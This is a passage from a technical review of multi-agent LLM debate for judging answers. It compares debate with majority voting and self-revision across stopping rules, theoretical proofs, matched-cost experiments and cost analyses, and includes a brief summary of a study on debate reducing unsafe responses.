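Hu and colleagues used only homogeneous panels, but Yang and colleagues paired different judges on LLMBar for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of two strong judges, gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points.

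The large gains may mostly reflect a weak judge adopting a strong judge's verdict. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debating GLM-5.1 reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. A developer with access to both could use the stronger one. Some of the improvement may also be a software artifact, because the program recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. Yang and colleagues didn't track how often this happened.

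### When to stop

Ten rounds are expensive, so Hu and colleagues designed a rule for stopping earlier. Let $S_t$ be the number of the $k = 7$ judges that are right about an item in round $t$. After each round, they fit the values of $S_t$ across the dataset with a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

$$S_t \sim w_t\,\text{BB}(k, \alpha_1, \beta_1) + (1-w_t)\,\text{BB}(k, \alpha_2, \beta_2)$$

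Each Beta-Binomial distribution works like Yang and colleagues' model of voting, in which every item has its own chance of a correct verdict. With two of them, the model can describe both items that the panel mostly gets right and items that it mostly gets wrong. The weight $w_t$ is the share of items in the first group. The expectation-maximization algorithm fits the model by repeatedly estimating how likely each item is to belong to each group, then refitting the groups.

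The fitted model gives a cumulative distribution $F_t$ for a judge's chance of being right. The rule compares it with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D_t = \max_{\psi}\left|F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi)\right|$$

The debate stops once $D_t$ has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Across the 22 cases, debates took two to eight rounds under this rule, and accuracy fell by at most 1.03 percentage points compared with running all ten rounds. But for Gemini, stopping every debate after three rounds was almost as accurate as using the rule, within about 0.6 points on each dataset. The rule took four to eight rounds.

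Fitting the model requires correct labels, because $S_t$ counts correct verdicts. It also requires many items, so the rule gives one stopping point for a whole dataset and doesn't show whether a particular debate is finished. A developer could use it on labeled examples to choose a number of rounds, then apply that number to new items. Stopping when the judges are unanimous needs no labels and works on each item separately.

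Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a rule that does decide item by item. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions together, and after each round Claude Opus 4.6 also served as a judge that scored how closely the three positions agreed. The rule adds up the evidence from these scores:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

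Here $s_r$ is the agreement score in round $r$. Morandi used 40 separate questions for each test to estimate $f_1$, the distribution of scores when the agents have usefully converged, and $f_0$, the distribution when they haven't. The debate stops when $\Lambda_R$ crosses an upper or lower limit.

On school maths, the rule stopped the debate after 1.01 rounds on average, with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for five fixed rounds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the debate ran to the limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions. The agreement scores looked the same whether the agents had settled on a right or a wrong answer, so the rule rarely had enough evidence to stop.

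Another approach lets the system decline to answer. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes acting only when a lower bound on the answer's reliability passes a threshold. The user sets the largest acceptable chance of acting on a wrong answer, and the method is guaranteed to stay within that limit if its assumptions about similar cases are correct.

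### Agreement within one debate and between two

Under Hu and colleagues' rule, a debate is "stable" when the distribution of right verdicts has stopped changing from round to round, even if individual verdicts are still changing. If as many judges switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, on similar items, the distribution stays the same and the rule can stop the debate.

In practice the panels tended to settle. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but by the second round most panels had all seven right or all seven wrong. Unanimity was a poor sign of accuracy, because Gemini's debates on JudgeBench reached the right verdict only 68.06% of the time. If nearly all of them ended unanimously, almost a third of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Debate can also hide how divided the judges were, which a vote would show, because a 4–3 split can become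 7–0.

A panel can agree unanimously and still reach a different verdict if the debate is repeated. Suppose each of seven judges independently picks answer A with probability 0.7 at the start, and everyone then joins the initial majority. Every debate ends in complete agreement, but two debates on the same item reach the same verdict only 78% of the time. If the starting probability is 0.55, they match just 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A seven-judge vote would produce the same figures, because in this example the discussion only makes the minority switch sides.

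Real judges may respond to the quality of the arguments, which could make debates more repeatable than this, or less repeatable if an early speaker makes a persuasive mistake. To find out, a researcher would have to run the whole debate several times on each item, with new first verdicts each time, and compute the repeat-run agreement of the final verdicts. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and convergence but not this measure.

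## Whether debate should beat a vote in theory

Hu and colleagues support their debate method with a proof that it is more accurate than a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that debate leaves a model's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Both proofs describe idealised judges, and their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about what a judge learns from reading other judges' verdicts.

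### A proof that debate wins

In Hu and colleagues' model, a judge has to decide how to read a task before it can give a verdict. For example, a judge comparing two replies might take the question to be mainly about accuracy or mainly about tone. Each judge starts with some belief in every possible reading $\theta$, then updates it using the task $x$ and the panel's responses $z_1, \ldots, z_n$:

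$$P(\theta \mid x, z) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

A response that fits one reading better than the others raises belief in that reading. The proof relies on four main assumptions:

- Given the reading, the judges' responses are independent of each other.
- The right reading makes a right verdict more likely than any wrong reading does, and it also fits the task best.
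- No judge rules out any reading at the start.
- At least one of the first responses fits the right reading better than any other.

From these, Hu and colleagues conclude that the judges' average accuracy rises every round and that the final verdict beats the initial vote.

The independence assumption is hard to defend once the judges have read each other's responses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if judges copy one another, but consider it reasonable when they all respond at the same time. After the first round, however, every judge has read the same responses, so responding at the same time doesn't make them independent. Suppose a mistaken argument is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. If all seven judges repeat it, the formula counts it as seven separate pieces of evidence and gives odds of 128 to 1 for the wrong reading instead of 2 to 1.

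One good first response isn't enough either. The proof shows that belief in the right reading is higher with that response than without it, but belief can still fall. Suppose two readings start out equally likely. One response is four times as likely under the right reading, and six others are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The combined odds for the right reading are 4 to 64, so belief in it falls from 50% to about 6%. Without the good response, it would have fallen to about 1.5%.

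If seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time, and the gap grows towards 30 points as the panel gets larger. The last step of the proof instead treats the initial vote as about as accurate as the average judge, with a correction that supposedly becomes negligible in large panels. A debate that raised these seven judges' average accuracy to 80% and ended in unanimous verdicts would still be less accurate than their initial vote. If every judge joined the initial majority, average accuracy would rise to 87%, but the panel's verdict would never differ from the vote's.

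In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, debate sometimes did clearly worse than the vote, and a lack of good first responses can't easily explain this. Debate can only do worse than a vote on items the vote got right, where several judges must have started with the right verdict. Unless those judges had reached it by bad reasoning, the problem was probably how the judges responded to each other.

### A proof that debate changes nothing on average

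Choi and colleagues leave the content of the arguments out of their model. A judge's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The judge draws a set of answer probabilities from it, then draws an answer using those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. After each round, the judge adds 1 to an answer's number for every judge that gave that answer, including itself.

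With two possible verdicts, this works like an urn that contains three balls for the right verdict and two for the wrong one. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another ball of the same kind. The right share starts at 0.6. It rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so its expected value after the draw is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

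The same holds when several judges answer at once. If the urn has $S$ balls, a share $p$ of them right, then $n$ verdicts add $np$ right balls on average. The expected new share is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale. The result makes sense because the verdicts that update the judges' beliefs come from those same beliefs. Five judges who are each right 60% of the time give three right verdicts on average, and counting the verdicts gives them no new information about which verdict is right.

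A vote can still help in this model, because it combines independent draws. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the most likely one by a margin $\Delta$, and there are $K$ possible answers, then a vote among $N > K/\Delta^2$ judges is wrong with probability at most

$$e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} - 1\right)^2}$$

This limit shrinks towards 0 as the panel grows, even if each judge is right less than half the time. It is loose for small panels. With two verdicts at 60% and 40%, it doesn't apply until there are more than 50 judges.

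Debate can make a vote slightly less accurate, because the judges no longer answer independently. In the urn model, five judges who each start with three right balls and two wrong ones reach a right majority 68.3% of the time before any debate. After one round in which they all read each other's verdicts, a new vote is right 66.7% of the time, although each judge is still right 60% of the time on average. If most of the first verdicts are wrong, all five judges become more likely to be wrong in the new vote.

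The proof requires a model's belief to equal the average belief of the judges it reads. This is true for identical judges that all read each other. It is also true for a single judge that rereads only its own verdict, so the theorem covers a simple form of self-revision.

In a mixed panel, the judges' beliefs can converge while their average stays the same, for example if every judge reads all the others and they all start with the same total number of balls. If one judge is right 90% of the time and another 50%, repeated rounds then bring both towards an expected 70%. In Yang and colleagues' debates on LLMBar, however, a small Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1 ended up almost as accurate as GLM-5.1 alone. Something in GLM-5.1's responses must have given it more influence than a simple count would.

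Choi and colleagues tested their theorem by tracking the average accuracy of five debating models from round to round. In one task, which resembled judging, the models picked the more helpful and less harmful of two texts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy was 46.1% in the first recorded round and 45.6% in the fifth. Accuracy was similarly flat on most of the other tasks, but on formal logic the same model fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic it averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round, while single copies working alone averaged 81.4%. The first exchange may therefore have caused a large drop that doesn't appear in the round-by-round figures.

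Flat average accuracy is also weaker evidence for a martingale than it seems. Suppose a panel starts at 80% accuracy on half the items and 20% on the other half, and every member then adopts the more likely answer. Accuracy rises to 100% on the first half and falls to 0% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. But belief has moved predictably on every item, which a martingale doesn't allow.

### What the urn implies for repeated debates

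The urn can also illustrate how far two debates on the same item would agree, if we simplify by assuming that judges speak one at a time and respond only to the number of verdicts on each side. Each draw matters less than the one before because the urn holds more balls, so the right share settles down in every run. The first draw can move that share by 10 percentage points, but once the urn holds 105 balls, a draw moves it by less than 1 point.

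Where a run settles depends heavily on its first few draws. Across many runs, the final share of right balls follows a Beta(3,2) distribution, with density $12x^2(1-x)$. About 80% of runs end with a share between 32% and 86%, and 69% of runs end with a right majority. Two separate runs end on the same side with probability

$$0.6875^2 + 0.3125^2 = 0.57$$

The table compares the urn with votes among independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

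| Procedure | Right majority | Two repeats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Urn starting with 3 right and 2 wrong balls | 69% | 57% |
| Vote among 5 independent judges | 68% | 57% |
| Vote among 25 independent judges | 85% | 74% |
| Urn starting with 30 right and 20 wrong balls | 92% | 86% |

The first urn uses an unlimited number of verdicts but is no more repeatable than five independent votes. Adding independent votes makes the outcome more repeatable, and so does starting the urn with more balls, which represents judges who give each new verdict less weight relative to their own initial belief. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that final answers improved when prompts made the copies hold on to their own answers for longer.

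### What would make belief move towards the truth

Suppose that each round also adds $m$ balls from another source, and a share $s$ of these are right. The expected new share of right balls becomes

$$p + \frac{m(s-p)}{S+n+m}$$

Belief in the right verdict rises on average only if $s$ is greater than $p$, so the extra evidence must favour the right verdict more strongly than the judges already do. Evidence that favours each side equally would pull every belief towards 50%. This would raise belief in the right verdict on items where the judges lean the wrong way and lower it where they lean the right way.

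Three papers from 2026 start from Choi and colleagues' model and propose different sources for this extra evidence. They tested mainly question answering.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds "private critique", a model's own assessment of the arguments it has read. Suppose the urn holds three right and two wrong balls, five peers' verdicts add five balls, and the critique adds two, favouring the right verdict 80% of the time. The expected share of right balls then rises from 60% to 63.3%. If the critique keeps its 20-point advantage over the current share, the next two rounds add only 2.1 and 1.5 points, because the urn is fuller each time. The judges' verdicts also become more alike, which reduces the benefit of a final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often peak after a few rounds.

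The theory assumes that the critique is good, so Liu and colleagues trained models to improve it. During training, a model saw two of its own conflicting solutions to a maths problem and earned a reward if it then reached the right answer. They compared this with ordinary training, which rewarded only answers the model gave without seeing earlier solutions. Five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base then debated for one round on four maths benchmarks. On average, debate was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than a vote after ordinary training, but 4.9 points more accurate than a vote after debate training. With a smaller model, the share of answers that went from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

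Critique can also favour the wrong side. On MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, the smaller model's debates were still 1.1 points less accurate than a vote after this training. The model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer answers dominated the debates. The maths training also didn't make debate better than a vote on HH-RLHF, where the best version scored 49.5% with a vote and 48.9% after debate. Guessing would score 50%, so this result is weak evidence of how debate works for a competent judge.

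In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the extra information is confidence. Each model reports how sure it is from 0 to 10, and a confident answer counts for more. Suppose a right verdict adds 0.8 of a ball on average and a wrong one 0.5. Using those averages in the original urn, the expected share after one verdict is

$$0.6 \times \frac{3.8}{5.8} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{5.5} = 0.611$$

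Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which is only approximately true, so a very small difference in confidence may not be enough to raise that belief.

The tested models barely met this condition before training. On hard questions, the chance that Qwen 2.5 7B was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was 57.6%, where 50% would mean its confidence was uninformative. Training it to report its confidence more accurately raised this to 75.4%. Further training taught the models to use each other's confidence in a debate. Across six question-answering benchmarks, Qwen's debates then beat a vote by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Llama 3.1 8B's debates ranged from 0.1 points worse than a vote to 6.2 points better.

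Some of this gain could come from the training itself. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained the models to combine answers without using confidence. Debates with confidence were more accurate than the control in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that confidence helped.

For those comparisons, both versions also started from more varied answers. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79.2% to 91.0%. The method is less promising for a judge with only two possible verdicts. If nine of ten sampled verdicts favour one answer and one favours the other, the method always includes the minority verdict, raising its share from one in ten to one in five at the start of the debate.

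Even if belief in the right answer rises, debate beats a vote only if it changes enough wrong majority verdicts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain over a vote as

$$\text{gain} = H R + Z I - V L$$

Here $V$ is the share of items that the vote gets right, $H$ is the share where the vote is wrong but at least one first answer is right, and $Z$ is the share where every first answer is wrong. Debate corrects a fraction $R$ of the items in $H$ and a fraction $I$ of those in $Z$, and turns a fraction $L$ of those in $V$ from right to wrong.

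Suppose a panel's vote is right on 80% of items, the vote is wrong but at least one judge is right on another 15%, and every judge is wrong on the last 5%. If debate corrects 40% of the verdicts in the middle group and none in the last, it gains 6 points. But if it also makes 8% of the vote's correct verdicts wrong, it loses 6.4 points and ends up 0.4 points below the vote.

A panel can adopt a minority's correct answer only if the evidence for it outweighs the majority's lead in votes. In Zhao and colleagues' model, checking an answer can add weight to it beyond the number of judges who gave it. If five judges split 4–1 and had no initial preference, the evidence for the lone correct verdict must outweigh the majority's three extra votes. The model doesn't explain where this evidence comes from. When Zhao and colleagues added correct evidence but kept the proposed answers fixed, the decisions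 changed, so the content of the evidence can matter as well as the number of judges behind each answer.

In their experiments, debate did not raise accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B but did for the newer Qwen3-4B. With a similar computing budget, ordinary debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% over eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples. Most of that difference came from one test of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, debate's average lead was 0.8 points.

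## Debate compared with controls of similar cost

Three judges that debate for three rounds make nine calls, so debate may beat a single call only because it uses eight more. The gain could come partly from counting several verdicts and partly from having each judge reconsider its own. To rule out these explanations, researchers compare debate with matched-cost controls, which use a similar number of calls or tokens for voting or self-revision. If debate beats both, the judges probably benefited from reading each other's reasons.

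Hu, Tan and colleagues compared debating judges with a vote that used far fewer calls than the debates. Most studies with more closely matched controls have measured question answering. Only one benchmark in the experiments below asks models to compare two texts as a judge would.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues proved that debate leaves average belief unchanged in their mathematical model. They also ran five copies of two small language models on seven benchmarks, comparing a vote on the copies' first answers with three kinds of debate. In the first, every copy read all the others' answers; in the second, each copy read only some of them; and in the third, a central copy combined all the answers. The table gives average accuracy, using the best result from two, three or five rounds for each kind of debate.

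| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each reads some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate, central copy | 66.7% | 60.9% |

The vote scored highest with both models, even though it used the least compute of any method except a single call. Longer debates were usually less accurate. When all the copies of Qwen read each other's responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% with two rounds to 70.5% with five.

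Qwen's gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two are about even, averaging 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic. A larger Qwen model, tested on two of the benchmarks, did about equally well with a vote and with the best debate.

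On HH-RLHF, the benchmark closest to judging, the best of nine debate settings for each model beat the vote, by 50.7% to 48.7% for Qwen and by 54.0% to 49.7% for Llama. But across all 18 results, debate beat the vote in nine and did worse in nine. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 comparisons, where random guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%, so none of the methods clearly beat guessing.

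Choi and colleagues also changed the debate rules so that copies followed the majority more closely. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each copy adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes made debate more like a vote and raised Qwen's average to about 76%, which was still slightly below the average for a majority vote.

### Replacing what the other agents say

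Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used controls that separate the effect of reading other agents from the effect of revising. Ten copies of one model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, and the most common final answer won. Before revising, each copy saw its own previous answer and one of the following:

- the answers and reasoning of the nine other copies (debate)
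- nothing else (self-revision)
- reasoning that other copies had written about different questions (unrelated reasoning)

GSM-Hard consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard is a set of multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Test and model | One call | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
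| GSM-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-revision beat debate in all six cases, and unrelated reasoning beat it in five. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. For the other two models, debate was significantly worse than the better control. However, most of the tests counted three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated maths may have helped because it contained useful methods.

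The self-revision condition also takes a vote over ten copies, so its gain over one call may come partly from voting. The first-round answers help separate the two effects. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of problems. No vote on those answers could have scored higher, so revision must account for at least 21 of the 35 points that self-revision gained over one call. For Ministral, a vote on the first answers scored 27.7%. Self-revision raised this to 48.3%, while debate lowered it to 20.7%.

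Huang and colleagues had found that revision usually hurt. It may have helped so much here because the first prompt allowed only four lines of reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna also prompted a single copy to work carefully and check its result. With this prompt, Qwen scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The single call beat debate in four of the six cases, all except Qwen and Ministral on GSM-Hard.

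Self-revision's lead over debate also depended on temperature. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, self-revision led by 6 points at a temperature of 0.4. At 0.7, debate led by 1.7 points, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Debate made the copies agree more than self-revision did. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-revision. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 90.1% and 81.7%. But debate was less accurate on both tests, so a developer who judged the methods by how much the copies agreed would have chosen the worse one.

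With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, accuracy varied more over three runs for debate (63%, 65% and 54%) than for self-revision (68%, 64% and 68%). With Ministral on GSM-Hard, it varied less for debate (18% to 23%) than for self-revision (44% to 55%). Three runs are too few to show which method is more repeatable, and overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

The vulnerability rate $v$ and the recovery rate $r$ explain much of what happened in the debates. In the two-state model of revision, accuracy settles at $r/(r+v)$, where gains and losses cancel. The table compares this value with the accuracy of individual copies after the last round.

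| Test and model | Vulnerability $v$ | Recovery $r$ | Accuracy where gains and losses cancel | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 37% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 60% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 44% |

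In five of the six cases, actual accuracy was within 6 points of the predicted value. The exception, Qwen on GSM-Hard, was still improving when the debate ended.

Bertalanič and Fortuna consider an exchange constructive when recovery exceeds vulnerability, as it did for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Because debate still did worse than self-revision there, they conclude that the final vote cancelled the gains. But at 60% accuracy, those rates mean that the exchange changed 7.7% of all answers from right to wrong and 7.6% from wrong to right, so there was no net gain for the vote to cancel.

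On GSM-Hard, debate between copies of Ministral often overturned a majority that was already right, with a vulnerability rate of 70%. In 100 cases, self-revision solved a problem that debate did not, and in 56 of those cases most of the copies had started the debate with the right answer.

### What the extra reading costs

With $N$ agents, $R$ rounds and $K$ peers for each agent to read, a debate adds

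$$N(R-1)K$$

messages to the prompts. Here that is 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 messages per problem. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, they account for almost all of the difference between debate's 18,240 tokens and self-revision's 5,396, because the two methods wrote nearly the same amount. Across the six cases, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision.

The difference in price can be smaller, because model providers usually charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard cost 1.9 times as much as self-revision, instead of 3.4 times.

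Bertalanič and Fortuna ran some smaller tests with other models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-revision. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, did better with debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 90%, compared with 87% after self-revision and 86% with a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, it did slightly worse with debate than with either control.

The largest gain from debate came from a team of five Llama and five Ministral copies. This team scored 62.0% with debate and 50.0% with self-revision on GSM-Hard, but 48.0% with debate and 54.5% with self-revision on MMLU-Hard. The results for the reasoning model and the mixed team come from only 100 questions per test, so they justify further testing but don't establish a general exception.

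### Nine samples or three debaters

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. For each model, three copies debated over three rounds, and the vote used nine independent samples. Both methods therefore used nine calls and nearly the same number of generated tokens.

| Test | One call | Debate | Vote of nine |
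|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate and the vote both beat a single call by 4 points on average. The only significant difference between them was on commonsense questions, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the copies of the model had to read each other's responses.

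The discussions corrected more errors than they introduced. About 7.6% of the copies' answers changed from wrong to right, and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. But a debate uses nine calls to produce three first answers and six revisions, while a vote uses them to produce nine first answers. The six extra independent answers can reduce errors through voting at least as well as the six revisions can.

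In a test with ten teams of three different models, most of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through the fifth round. Each round added three calls, so the test doesn't show that an exchange is better than using those calls for more samples. It does suggest that anyone who uses debate should try a single exchange before adding more.

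Mixing models didn't give debate an advantage on average either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote of nine samples from the same models averaged 89.4%. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. When all three models were strong, the combination most like a panel of leading judges, debate was ahead by 0.4 points, which was statistically reliable but would rarely justify the extra tokens.

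Assigning personas lowered debate's average from 84.4% to 81.9%. In ChatEval, by contrast, debate helped ChatGPT only when the judges had different roles. Ferreira and colleagues used deliberately odd personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so their result may not apply to roles such as fact-checker. Still, three nearly identical personas did more harm than three very different ones, which suggests that the harm came from role-playing rather than from disagreement between the personas.

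### Length limits can decide the winner

A limit on text length can affect one method more than another. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, the debate transcripts filled the space available to the models, and five models then returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected debates with more space.

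On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a length limit instead favored debate, which at first led the vote by 3.2 points. Some reasoning models were limited to 4,096 tokens, which cut off many independent samples before they reached an answer. The limit hurt debate less because debaters could build on each other's conclusions. With a higher limit, the vote scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

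Bertalanič and Fortuna had the same difficulty with Ministral on MMLU-Hard. With responses limited to 350 tokens, 82% of final-round debate responses ended before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit against self-revision from 26.3 points to 3.3.

Judges of long documents or coding sessions may be especially prone to empty or unfinished verdicts, since each debater's prompt must include the whole item as well as the other judges' reasons. Comparisons of the methods should count these verdicts separately from wrong ones.

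### Two results in favour of debate

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that debate beat a vote with the same number of calls. The task was to label products from a photograph and a title, for example by choosing a shoe's heel height from a list. This resembles judging more than solving a maths problem does, because the model weighs evidence and picks one of a few labels. On 1,610 products, GPT-4o scored 85.68% with one call, 86.69% with a vote of ten calls and 87.91% with two copies debating for five rounds.

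The debate figure is too high for a fair comparison. It matches the result of choosing the best round separately for each of the five product categories, which requires knowing the correct labels. In a separate table, Huang and Caragea report 86.83% for the same two copies after exactly five rounds, although the category scores there imply 87.2%. On these figures, debate leads the vote by between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

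The case for debate is stronger when the debates are short. A two-round debate between two copies of the model scored 87.42% with only four calls, 0.7 points more than the vote of ten. It judged about 12 more of the 1,610 products correctly, but this was the best of seven debate settings, so the gain could partly be luck. Adding more agents to the two-round debate lowered accuracy.

The other favourable result, on safety, comes from *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025). Groups of three models responded to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and revised their responses over three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, averaged over all rounds.

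| Method | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi 3.5 mini | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

Debate beat self-revision in both groups. It did much better when another model, GPT-4o-mini, questioned the debaters about gaps in their reasoning. Part of that gain may come from adding a different model. Asad and colleagues also found an improvement when a weaker open model asked the questions, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini.

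The comparison with repeated sampling is less informative. In the second group, an average of 42.7% of the five independent responses were unsafe. Taking more samples can't be expected to improve this average, because nothing combines the responses or selects the best one. At least one of a model's five responses was safe on about 70% of the prompts, so choosing well among them could have reduced the unsafe share to 29.7%, close to that of the best debate.

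Self-critique guided by written safety rules did better on HarmBench than any of these debates, with unsafe shares of 15.4% and 8.3% in the two groups. It did worse than debate with a questioner on CoSafe, a benchmark of less direct requests. Debaters that also kept a memory of lessons from earlier failures usually beat self-critique on both benchmarks, but the memory supplied information that judges in an ordinary debate don't have.

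HarmBench also contains only prompts that call for caution, so anything that makes a model more cautious lowers its error rate. A judge has to accept good answers as well as reject bad ones. Asad and colleagues give evidence that discussion can make responses safer, but they didn't test whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

### Using debate only when the votes disagree

Debate could be useful for certain items even if it is no better than a vote on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tests whether disagreement in a vote that takes little compute can identify those items. A single answer, a vote of three and a two-agent debate with a moderator were each allowed up to 960 written tokens per question. The debates used far more of this limit than the votes did, so the comparison slightly favours debate.

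On 300 questions that required combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with one answer, 40.3% with a vote and 43.7% with debate. At least one of the three methods was right on 57.7% of questions, so a perfect choice of method for each question would add 14 points to debate's score. Some of that potential gain is luck. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will be right in at least one of three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, but the question can't be used to predict which attempt will succeed.

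The table shows what debate changed, depending on how far the three votes agreed.

| Llama's three votes | Questions | Wrong in the vote, right after debate | Right in the vote, wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate gave a clear net gain only when all three votes differed. A rule that used debate for those questions and the vote for the rest scored 45.0%, 1.3 points higher than always debating. For Ministral 3 8B, the same rule scored 50.7%, 1.7 points higher than the model's best single method. These gains are not statistically significant, either separately or combined.

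Disagreement mainly identified questions where debate was unlikely to do harm. The questions that debate corrected were spread fairly evenly over the three groups, so the rule missed 31 of the 47. By Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's counts, 17 of the missed questions had unanimous votes and 14 had two-to-one splits, although they describe the missed cases as unanimous but wrong votes.

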